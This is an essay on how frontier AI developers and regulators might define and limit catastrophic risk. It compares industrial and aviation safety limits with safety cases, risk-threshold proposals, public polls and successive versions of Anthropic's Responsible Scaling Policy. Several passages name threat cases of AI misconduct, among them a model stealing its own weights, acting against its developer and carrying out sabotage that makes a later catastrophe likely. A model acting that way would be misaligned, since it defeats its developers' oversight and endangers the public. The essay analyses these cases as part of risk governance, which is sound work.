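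In Britain, some experts opposed telling the public about such figures. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, described their views when it published its own account of nuclear risk. Many thought risk estimates were too uncertain, and too difficult for most people to grasp. Others said that ordinary people only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that public discussion would provoke objections to things that didn't really bother them. The HSE replied that many people were bothered about nuclear power and ought to have an accurate account of the risks. It was acting on a recommendation by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station.

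### Fifty deaths in one accident

The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets out how the agency decides whether a risk is tolerable. It divides risks into three regions. The HSE regards the smallest risks as broadly acceptable and usually asks for no further reduction. It treats risks in the middle region as tolerable if they bring a benefit and the people responsible keep them as low as is reasonably practicable. It rules out the largest risks whatever their benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow them.

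The HSE's upper limit on an individual's risk of death is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. Actual risks were mostly far lower. In the year to 2000, the death rate for workers in farming, forestry and related industries was 1 in 12,984. The public's annual risk of death from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million. These limits were therefore a backstop, and most of the pressure to improve came from the duty to reduce risks that were already below them.

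Limits on individual risk don't address the chance that many people will die together, for the same reason that the American goals don't. The HSE has a separate criterion for this, which treats an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds about 1 in 5,000 per year. California's law on frontier AI also uses the number 50 but doesn't set a frequency limit.

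The table below illustrates how the criterion could extend to larger accidents under two assumptions. Its figures are not official limits. In the middle column, the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. In the last column, it is inversely proportional to the square of the number of deaths, so such an accident must be a hundred times as rare.

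| Deaths in one accident | Permitted per year, in proportion | Permitted per year, with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 50,000 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 billion |
| 5 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 trillion |

In the middle column, deaths multiplied by frequency always gives 0.01 deaths a year. Someone who thinks one accident killing 500 people is worse than ten accidents killing 50 each would want frequencies closer to those in the last column. In both columns, as the number of deaths rises, the permitted frequency soon becomes far too low to check against experience.

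The HSE itself doubts that frequency alone can always determine whether a risk is acceptable. It says society regards some risks as unacceptable, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. It also gives the example of a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, on which four young people died. Ministers then asked for a consultation on licensing companies that run such activities. The public wanted licensing, even though the historical risk of death was low and governments normally reserve licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear installations. Licensing began in 1996.

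Enforcement of limits on large accidents has been weaker than the figures suggest. The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident is possible, such as chemical works, says the agency's policy is "not to enforce risk reduction for risks which are purely societally based", meaning risks that are a concern only because many people might die at once. It says companies should voluntarily take measures of low or reasonable cost. The possible death toll can still affect how much a company has to spend. British companies can refuse a safety measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and the HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that this judgement should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

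### What the published limits made possible

Defining classes of failure has its clearest benefit in certification. An airliner manufacturer must give the FAA a list of possible failures, with the class of each and the reasons for believing it is rare enough. For complex systems, a catastrophic failure normally requires a detailed analysis with calculations, while a minor one requires much less. A reviewer can object that the manufacturer has put a failure in the wrong class, that its estimate of a component's reliability is too optimistic, or that two systems it treats as independent share a cable. The manufacturer must then answer the objection or change the design.

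Published limits also help people audit a regulator's decisions. When the NRC considers whether an old plant needs new equipment, its staff can compare the plant's estimated risk with a published goal. An outside group with the estimates can make the same comparison. The dispute over whether the nuclear goals should be 0.1% or 1% was possible because the NRC had proposed a figure and asked for comments.

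The standard is public, but the evidence that an aircraft meets it may not be, because the manufacturer can treat its safety analysis as proprietary. Under FAA guidance, a company that wants to modify an aircraft may have to redo part of the analysis if the manufacturer refuses to share its data. Members of the public can dispute the one-in-a-billion limit, but they usually have to rely on the regulator to check whether a particular aircraft meets it.

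### What frontier AI lacks

Aviation regulators started from accident records when they set their limit. Frontier AI has no comparable record, because no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe with thousands of deaths, and we can infer little from this about how likely one is. A common statistical rule says that if an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, we can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/*n* per trial. Suppose that ten companies have each operated frontier models for three years without a catastrophe. That gives 30 company-years, so the rule excludes only annual risks above about 10% per company. A company's actual risk could still be 5% a year or 1 in 10,000.

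Even this calculation assumes that the risk stays the same, but developers keep releasing more capable models. The FAA lets a manufacturer rely on an earlier system's good record if the manufacturer can show that the new system is closely similar in design and use. An AI developer would struggle to show this for a model marketed on its ability to do things its predecessor couldn't.

Regulators also know roughly how bad the worst aircraft accident could be, since a crash can kill only the people on board and some people on the ground. A reactor accident can affect a much larger area, but engineers can estimate how much radioactive material is in the core and where it might go. The worst outcome from an AI system is harder to limit in advance, since many copies of a model can run at once and the harm depends on what people, or the model itself, use it to do. Without an upper bound on deaths,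 nobody can say which row of the table above applies.

Third, developers lack a known mechanism of failure. Hydraulic engineers can list the ways a pump fails and count how often each happens. Developers train a frontier model on data instead of assembling it from parts with known failure rates, and they can't yet list all the ways it might go wrong. They also can't assume that its safeguards fail independently. If a developer uses a second copy of a model to check the first, both may make the same mistake, much as one burst tyre can disable two hydraulic systems. Finally, developers can't take from the aviation figures a method for estimating how often somebody will deliberately use a model to build a weapon, because those figures leave out sabotage.

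These gaps make it hard to state or verify a probability, but a developer can define severity without one. It is harder to say whether developers can also adopt numerical limits on likelihood.

The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. The HSE similarly says that when the evidence is uncertain, it may have to give more weight to a hazard's consequences than to its likelihood. Under either approach, a developer that can't calculate the chance of a catastrophe would still have to say which catastrophe it is guarding against and what safeguards it must have in place.

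## Proposals for stating how much catastrophic risk is too much

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a way for developers to use numerical limits on the likelihood of catastrophe even though nobody can yet reliably measure a frontier model's risk. The developer sets a limit, works out which abilities could push a model over it, and tests for those abilities.

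### From a tolerated risk to a test

The proposal has three steps.

1. State a risk threshold. It can be an exact figure, a range (such as 1–5%, or 10,000–100,000 deaths) or a description in words.
2. Use the risk threshold to set capability thresholds. The developer works out how a model could contribute to the harm, and which abilities would make the harm more likely than the limit allows.
3. Decide mainly by the capability thresholds. If a model has one of the abilities, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

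The second step is the hardest to picture, so here is an example in which every number is invented.

1. A developer decides to tolerate at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people and would not have happened without its model.
2. It estimates that five people a year with basic laboratory training will seriously try to use the model for such an attack.
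3. Somebody who has made a pathogen still has to produce enough of it and release it effectively. The developer puts the chance of this at 1 in 50 and assumes that the model doesn't help.
4. If the model raises each person's chance of making the pathogen by *p*, the yearly chance of an attack rises by about 5 × *p* × 1/50, or *p*/10. To stay within the limit, *p* can be at most 1 in 1,000.
5. Nobody can test this with a real pathogen. The developer's advisers judge that a model would only help that much if it could coach a beginner through difficult laboratory work. The developer therefore chooses a harmless procedure of similar difficulty and recruits 200 beginners, half with the model and half with only the internet. If at least 15 more people succeed in the group with the model, the model has crossed the capability threshold.

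The result depends heavily on the estimates. If fifty people a year would try instead of five, the limit on *p* falls to 1 in 10,000. Experts use judgement rather than a formula to get from 1 in 1,000 to a difference of 15 people.

Once the developer has this chain of estimates, it could skip the test with beginners and calculate the yearly risk of each new model. Koessler and colleagues advise against basing release decisions on this calculation for now, because the estimates are too unreliable and a calculation can give a bad decision a "veneer of plausibility". A manager who wants to release a model could lower the estimated number of attackers from five to two, which would cut the estimated risk by 60%. A test result, such as 15 beginners completing the procedure, is harder to dispute. If risk estimates become more reliable, Koessler and colleagues would give them a more direct role.

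Capability thresholds derived in this way still depend on the guesses, but the developer makes those guesses before it has a finished model that it wants to sell. Koessler and colleagues see this as a protection against motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for the conclusion that suits them.

A developer can set capability thresholds without stating a risk threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers' published policies partly on whether they state the most risk the company will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. One developer, which scored 7% on this criterion, has a capability threshold for models that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Testers can look for that ability, but nobody outside the company can tell whether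 it chose this threshold because it would accept a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance of an attack.

### Naming the outcomes that must not happen

A developer writing a safety case has a similar problem, because the claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe" is too general to check. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for making such a case, and the second is to specify unacceptable outcomes. Its examples include an AI system developing weapons of mass destruction and a model's weights leaving the company's server. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who obtains them can run a copy.

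The developer first describes the whole system and where it will operate, including the many copies of the model, the monitoring software and the staff who review its outputs. It then specifies the unacceptable outcomes and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders can't steal the weights. Next, it divides the system into smaller parts and argues that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone. Finally, it argues that the parts aren't likely to cause one in combination.

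A developer might argue that a model won't steal its own weights because it lacks the skill, because monitoring would stop it, or because it reliably behaves as intended and wouldn't try. For much more advanced systems, Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved trustworthy.

A model's weights leaving a server is an event that could lead to a later catastrophe, much like the core damage that nuclear regulators limit. Investigators can establish whether the weights have left while there is still time to respond.

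Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as large-scale devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They say an AI system causes a catastrophe if it would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. If a terrorist group asks a chatbot for help but would probably have succeeded with textbooks alone, the chatbot didn't cause the attack under this definition. The definition covers both deliberate misuse and AI systems acting on their own.

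Clymer and colleagues give, as an example of an acceptable limit, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a "deployment window", the period for which the safety case applies. The annual risk this allows depends heavily on the length of the window. A developer that renewed its case every month, each time at the limit, would run a risk of about 1.2% a year. With a five-year window, the risk would be about 0.02% a year. They also want the limit to be lower for worse outcomes, on a scale that could run from 10–100 deaths to "total human disempowerment".

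A list of unacceptable outcomes may be incomplete. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that evaluators hear both sides, as in a trial. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, which Habli wrote with Shaun Feakins and Phillip Morgan, objects that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The second point weakens the first, since a ministry that refused to replace safety cases may have had no objection to using both.

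Their main criticism is that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the practice. Clymer and colleagues concentrate on the decision to deploy a system. In aerospace, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An equivalent case for AI would cover earlier choices, such as whether to train the model on material about weapons. This criticism seems right, and it applies to definitions too. A definition of failure that covers only released models leaves out whatever a model does inside the company.

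*Clear, Compelling Arguments* also questions the severity cut-off. Suppose a developer accidentally trains a system to pursue a slightly different goal from the one it intended. Habli and his co-authors ask whether this becomes a hazard only when it could cost billions of dollars, and who decides. A developer can partly answer this by separating "hazard" from "catastrophe". It can record the faulty goal as a hazard however little damage the goal has done so far, and use the cut-off only to decide which outcomes require the strictest limits. But a safety case that covers only catastrophes gives the developer no reason to keep that record.

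Another difficulty comes from multiplying likelihood by severity. If human extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero is an infinite risk, and one in a trillion looks no better than one in ten. Habli and his co-authors answer with the British rule that a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate. This doesn't quite work, because no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm. A developer could instead count extinction as a finite harm of eight billion deaths. Extending the HSE's limit for 50 deaths in proportion would then make the highest tolerable chance of extinction 1 in 800 billion per year, and the developer has no way to show that it meets such a limit.

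### The demand for published numbers

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that AI developers can't set any limit on the harm from frontier AI short of human extinction, which leading developers themselves mention. The three wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, but it gives their own views. They call most human projects "bounded", meaning that the people involved can estimate how badly things might go. Bridge builders, for example, know that even the worst possible collapse won't kill a billion people.

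They argue that a developer's framework typically lists the dangers its staff can foresee, describes tests for them and promises safeguards. The list will be incomplete, the tests will miss some abilities, and some safeguards will fail. Continuing to build more capable models is therefore reasonable only if the risk from everything the framework misses is small. A developer that continues without estimating that risk is assuming it is small without justification.

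As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer estimates the remaining risk from the dangers on its list at 0.1%, and the risk from dangers nobody has thought of is 2%. An account of only the listed dangers would understate the total risk by a factor of about twenty, even if every statement in it were true.

Collman and colleagues reviewed five frameworks as they stood in early 2025 and found that none provided for putting probabilities on anything. They ask developers to publish at least the following:

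- the total risk that the developer expects to cause
- how reliable its safeguards are
- how often its tests will raise a false alarm or miss a real danger, and how it trades one error against the other
- how much risk it is willing to accept after applying its safeguards
- how it arrived at each number

A developer that justifies its work by its benefits would also have to estimate those benefits. It would then either stop or explain why the work was worth continuing. If public disclosure is impossible, Collman and colleagues want developers to share the numbers at least with auditors and regulators who can halt the work.

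They think extinction is very likely if current research continues, and they expect honest risk estimates to make the companies look reckless. A reader can reject that forecast and still accept the demand. A developer that believes the risk is one in a million would presumably be glad to publish that figure and its reasons.

The usual objection is that such numbers would be guesses, and printing "0.3%" makes a guess look like a measurement. Koessler and colleagues share this worry about relying on risk estimates. Readers might treat the figure like an aircraft manufacturer's failure rate, which is calculated from records of real parts, even though a few people in a meeting came up with it.

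Collman and colleagues accept that the numbers would be guesses. They would let a developer estimate a 5% chance of catastrophe "through pathways we have not anticipated". They argue that even a guess to the nearest factor of ten is useful, because people should act very differently if the chance of disaster is 20% than if it is 0.2%. When a developer understands little, its estimate should be correspondingly uncertain.

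The objection has some force against estimates of risk but very little against limits, because a developer can state a limit before it can measure the risk. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is just as precise when a driver's speedometer is broken, though the driver should go slower to be sure of keeping to it. Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend a larger safety margin where the harm would be irreversible.

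The developer also has to say what it will do when its estimate is too imprecise to compare with the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, the developer could claim to meet the limit by citing the lower end. Requiring the upper end to be below the limit would prevent this. It would also stop many projects because too little is known about their risk, which Collman and colleagues would probably see as an advantage.

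Experts are willing to give such estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, which collects experts' judgements over several rounds. In it, 272 experts estimated how likely AI was to cause different levels of harm over five years, from negligible to catastrophic, in ten areas including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democratic norms.

The study shows that experts can fill in such a scale, but it can't show that their answers are accurate. Participation was also selective. The researchers invited 826 experts through the two recruitment channels where they could track responses, and 163 completed the survey. The severity scale had a gap. "Severe" financial loss ran from $100 million to $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss started at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion was neither. The researchers knew about the gap, which appeared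 when they raised the catastrophic threshold. A developer that left the same gap in a safety framework could have a $50 billion accident and still meet its own definition of safety.

### What risk the public says it would accept

Estimates from experts don't settle how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and suggest that regulators could consult the public. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on discussions with a narrower group, at a roundtable in Berkeley in November 2024 and an online workshop that December. The participants came from universities, industry, civil society and government, and did not necessarily endorse the recommendations.

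The most direct evidence of how much risk the public would accept is a survey of 933 Australians by University of Queensland researchers, described in Noetel (2026), *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation | 94% |
| Would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% |
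| Would refuse a 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and 20 more years of life | About half |
| Trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe | 23% |

A majority would also support a 50-year delay.

Nobody could use the aviation result as a limit, because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. Noetel gives the risk of dying on a flight as 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. If people had a billion conversations with chatbots every day, one death per 30 million conversations would be about 33 deaths a day, or 12,000 a year, which is 80 times the yearly number for aviation. Respondents who want AI to be as safe as flying could mean the risk per use or the number of deaths per year, and most have probably never had to choose between them.

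Noetel's headline figure of 4,000 seems to compare yearly deaths. He illustrates it with five Dreamliners crashing every day, which would kill about 600,000 people a year, or 4,000 times 150. This average spreads the expected deaths from an unlikely but enormous catastrophe evenly over the years, although the deaths would come all at once or not at all.

He also cites expert forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% to 12%. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is between about 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 600 per year. Even the lower figure is above the HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for an accident that kills 50 people, though the forecasts cover AI worldwide and the HSE meant its limit for single industrial sites.

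The questions about trade-offs are more useful because they name probabilities, but they still don't reveal the highest risk people would accept. Somebody could support the ten-year delay whether they thought 0.5% was far too high or fine. The question about climate change and longer lives comes closest to revealing a limit. About half of respondents refused a 1% risk even for very large benefits, so a developer running that risk could hardly claim general consent. Noetel's article doesn't define "catastrophic", and respondents who pictured a million deaths may have answered differently from those who pictured extinction.

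American polling suggests that people may not hold such views firmly. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and only about 2% did both. Perhaps many voters don't believe the answer they gave. Or they may believe it but think no politician will do anything about it, in which case their low ranking of the issue isn't evidence that they accept the risk.

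Voters seem clearer about who should set the rules. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, who preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. The poll did not establish how strict they wanted those standards to be.

### Why severity affects timing

Most industries have learned what "safe" should mean through decades of failures that were terrible for the victims but limited in number. Collman and colleagues use the example of cars to explain why AI can't follow this path. Manufacturers mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died in crashes that a belt would have made survivable, but society went on, studied the crashes and changed the cars.

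A first definition of safety will almost certainly contain mistakes. People can correct it after a recoverable failure, but not after one that kills everybody or permanently takes control away from humans. The developer therefore needs an adequate definition for those failures before exposing people to the risk.

Irreversibility is a matter of degree, which limits this argument. An attack that kills 1,000 people is irreversible for them, but a government could still rewrite its rules the next month. For catastrophes of that size, the argument is about how much harm people suffer before the rules improve. The claim that learning from experience is impossible applies only to catastrophes near the level of extinction. Koessler and colleagues' point about motivated reasoning supports early definitions at any severity, because a company will find it easier to set a strict limit before it has a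 product that breaches that limit.

The meaning of "before exposure" also depends on the danger. Exposure to misuse by customers begins at release. If thieves could take the weights, or the model could act against its developer, exposure begins earlier, during training or internal use. Collman and colleagues criticise Anthropic's 2025 framework for having standards for deployment and security but none for training.

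Developers know least about a danger before they have encountered it, so they may define it badly. A company might define a dangerous model as one that passes a virology exam, then find two years later that every model passes and that the exam never predicted who could make a pathogen. It would have spent its effort on the wrong test, and may have reassured the public with it. Anthropic has given related reasons for not committing to specifics too early.

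A developer can avoid much of this by deciding early which outcomes it must prevent and setting the tests later. It can say that a future model must not help anybody kill 1,000 people, and how small the chance of that must be, before it understands how the model will work. Koessler and colleagues say one advantage of risk thresholds is that they don't lock a company into premature safety measures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* similarly criticises Clymer and colleagues for wanting to turn parts of safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change as the system does. The developer can revise its argument and evidence each year without changing the outcome it has to prevent.

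The outcomes in a definition can also become outdated. A definition that counts only deaths and financial losses would leave out a gradual loss of human control in which nobody dies. Developers therefore need to be able to add outcomes as they learn of new dangers. It is more suspicious if a developer deletes an outcome or raises the number of deaths that counts as a catastrophe, particularly when a new model is about to exceed the old limit. Requiring developers to publish the old wording, the new wording and their reasons would at least let outsiders see such changes.

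The developer also needs a rule for the period before a good test exists. In the earlier example, recruiting 200 beginners and running the trial might take a year, and the developer could finish two more models in the meantime. The rule could require it to hold those models back, or to treat them as if they had crossed the capability threshold and apply the stronger safeguards. Without such a rule, the developer could name an unacceptable outcome, promise a test and keep releasing models while it worked on the test.

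## Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without the model (Anthropic, 2023). Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current policy has no such figures, and Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do about the risk.

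The 2023 definition specified which harms counted, how severe they had to be and how they had to be linked to the model. A footnote excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, which Anthropic called important but outside the document's scope. The figures for deaths and financial damage don't match very well. If a government values preventing one death at $10 million, 5,000 deaths equal $50 billion, so a purely financial disaster would have to be several times worse before it counted.

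Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) rather than saying how likely a catastrophe it would accept. The levels were loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A system that can only play chess is ASL-1. Anthropic placed its own model at the time, Claude 2, in ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks designed to reveal early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

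Each level came with required safeguards. Anthropic committed to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The definition was therefore tied to a commitment to act, even though it lacked a risk threshold.

### Problems of measurement

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, examined version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to measure catastrophic risk. Nobody can observe this risk directly, so Anthropic has to infer it from test results and then assign the model a level. Kasirzadeh asked whether the levels reflect the real risk and whether different people using the same method would reach the same answer, and she found six problems.

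One problem is that the definition concerns a single model. An attacker might combine several models that are each harmless alone, or widespread automation might add up to a catastrophe even if no single system posed much danger. The condition that the harm "wouldn't have occurred without it" makes this worse. Suppose a terrorist could have got the same help from either of two companies' models. Removing either model alone would not have prevented the attack, so neither model caused a catastrophe under the definition. Anthropic had partly dealt with this. When it assigned a safety level, it compared its model with a world that excluded other companies' language models, and it explained that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable.

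Kasirzadeh also objected that the definition covers only harms that AI causes directly. AI could start an arms race between countries, or misinformation could gradually destroy trust in democratic institutions, and neither would qualify. The definition does miss these harms, but a company can't easily test a model for its contribution to an arms race, and Kasirzadeh conceded that a tool for predicting such long causal chains would have to handle enormous complexity.

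She then criticized the figures themselves. Anthropic gave no reason for choosing thousands of deaths rather than 10,000 or 100,000, and a developer could argue for a higher number to put its own system in a lower class of risk. She wanted international groups of ethicists, economists, policymakers and AI researchers to set and justify the figures. Aviation authorities also guessed when they assumed that an aircraft has a hundred possible catastrophic failures, so a figure can be useful without a rigorous derivation. The more serious problem is that Anthropic set the figures for its own products, whereas in aviation regulators made the guess.

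Two of Kasirzadeh's other objections concern how the definition of catastrophe is applied. Testers may be less inventive than real attackers, so a model that passes may still be dangerous. Anthropic also had no adequate way of holding itself responsible if it assigned a dangerous model too low a level. Kasirzadeh's remaining objection, that the higher levels had no definitions, became important in 2025.

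### From figures to "plain meaning"

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which appears to be the latest version as of early October 2026, lists most of the changes below.

| Version | Effective | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Defined catastrophe with example figures and committed to pause |
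| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general case that a model is far from dangerous abilities |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping states' weapons programmes, and dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause |
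| 3.1 | April 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automated research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automated research again |

In the first footnote of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic now defines "catastrophic risk" broadly as the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, such as threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term "in its plain meaning" and deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. Version 3.0 of the policy (2026) has the same footnote.

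Suppose somebody uses a model to make a nerve agent and kills 3,000 people. This is plainly a catastrophe under the 2023 definition, but it is hard to say whether it is one under the 2026 footnote. Most people would call 3,000 murders catastrophic, but the attack wouldn't threaten humanity's existence and might not destabilise any global system. A critic who thinks Anthropic ignored such an attack can appeal to the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic", and Anthropic can answer with the narrower one.

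Anthropic has a practical reason for keeping legal definitions out of the policy, because governments may choose different numbers and later change them. But it could have kept a number of its own, like the one it had in 2023. The law applies to the company whatever the footnote says, so the figures still matter for its legal duties, but they no longer help readers interpret its voluntary policy.

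Anthropic now gives much of the detail in four capability thresholds. The first covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary in a database of AI policies, describes a similar threshold in version 2.0 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The second threshold covers AI systems with enough access and skill to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The definitions of the remaining two, for novel weapons and automated research, changed considerably within a few months.

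### A weapon as harmful as COVID-19

In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing. The weapons had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In May, Anthropic lowered the damage requirement to the potential for events comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but required much more of the model, which must now be able to replace the scarce experts who are currently the main barrier to developing such weapons.

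Anthropic describes the team as having millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading international programmes. The experts are a small group of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds of people. The model crosses the threshold if the team could use it to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, when without the model the team would have had to recruit one of those specialists. Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline, which excludes any newer models from rivals that the team can access.

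The new wording is stricter about severity but more lenient about ability, so neither version is more cautious in every case. A model that let a team without a specialist make something about as harmful as COVID-19 would cross the May threshold but probably not the February one. A model that doubled a team's chance of making something far worse, but only if the team already had a specialist, could cross the February threshold but not the May one.

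Biologists could dispute this threshold by arguing that a weapon a tenth as deadly as COVID-19 would still be monstrous, or that the main barrier is laboratory skill rather than rare expertise. They could also ask what "comparable" means, since COVID-19 killed millions of people, closed schools and cost trillions of dollars, and a weapon could match one of these effects without the others. The threshold is also at least a thousand times more severe than the low end of the 2023 example, although the separate threshold for weapons that need less expertise covers some smaller attacks.

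### Twice the normal rate of progress

Although automated research isn't a harm in itself, Anthropic has a threshold for it because AI systems that speed up AI development could make all the other threats develop very quickly. A model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably for reasons related to automated research.

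By dramatic acceleration Anthropic means double the rate of progress, which it explains with the following example.

1. In a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get 3 times as much out of it.
2. Together these have the effect of 3 × 3, or 9 times, as much computing power.
3. Two normal years would therefore bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times.
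4. Doubling the rate means fitting two normal years into one, so the gain in a single year has to be about 81-fold.

Progress of this kind multiplies from year to year, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year (9 × 9). An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. The threshold is even harder to reach if AI researchers improve only the algorithms. With computing power growing 3-fold as usual, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in one year, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress.

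The rate must also be double what Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, caused much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not count AI offsetting a slowdown in progress as crossing the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly gain from 9-fold to 3-fold, but AI systems doing research keep it at 9-fold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without them, because two years of 3-fold gains would be needed to match one 9-fold gain. But the overall rate hasn't risen, and it may stay the same. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which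 better AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, and that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

Under this wording, AI can speed up progress without crossing the threshold, as two statements from September 2026 illustrate. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. In the same month, Dario Amodei said that AI's role in building AI had sped up progress. Both statements can be true. If the yearly gain rose from 9-fold to 27-fold, for example, progress would be one and a half times as fast, which is an acceleration but less than a doubling.

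Because the threshold has a number in it, critics can dispute it. They could argue that one and a half times the normal rate is already dangerous if safeguards improve at their old pace, or question which generations of models Anthropic used as its baseline. Anthropic doesn't specify how to measure overall capabilities, so they could also choose another measure and get another rate. But Anthropic has the internal data on how much its models contribute, and it decides whether the doubling has happened.

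Anthropic has also worded this threshold three ways in five months. In February it was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The July change excluded a case that some readers had thought might count, when the threshold could soon have had consequences. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable on its own terms, and readers can judge it only because the company published it.

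### What version 3.0 removed

Before February 2026, the policy began with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment appears in both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The commitment doesn't specify an acceptable level, but it implies that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't reach one.

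Version 3.0 has no such commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, it will keep the ASL-3 protections it already has, publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and maintain a list of safety goals called a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The stronger measures are mostly recommendations to the industry. For example, Anthropic recommends that at the two thresholds just described, developers protect their models' weights against theft to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation.

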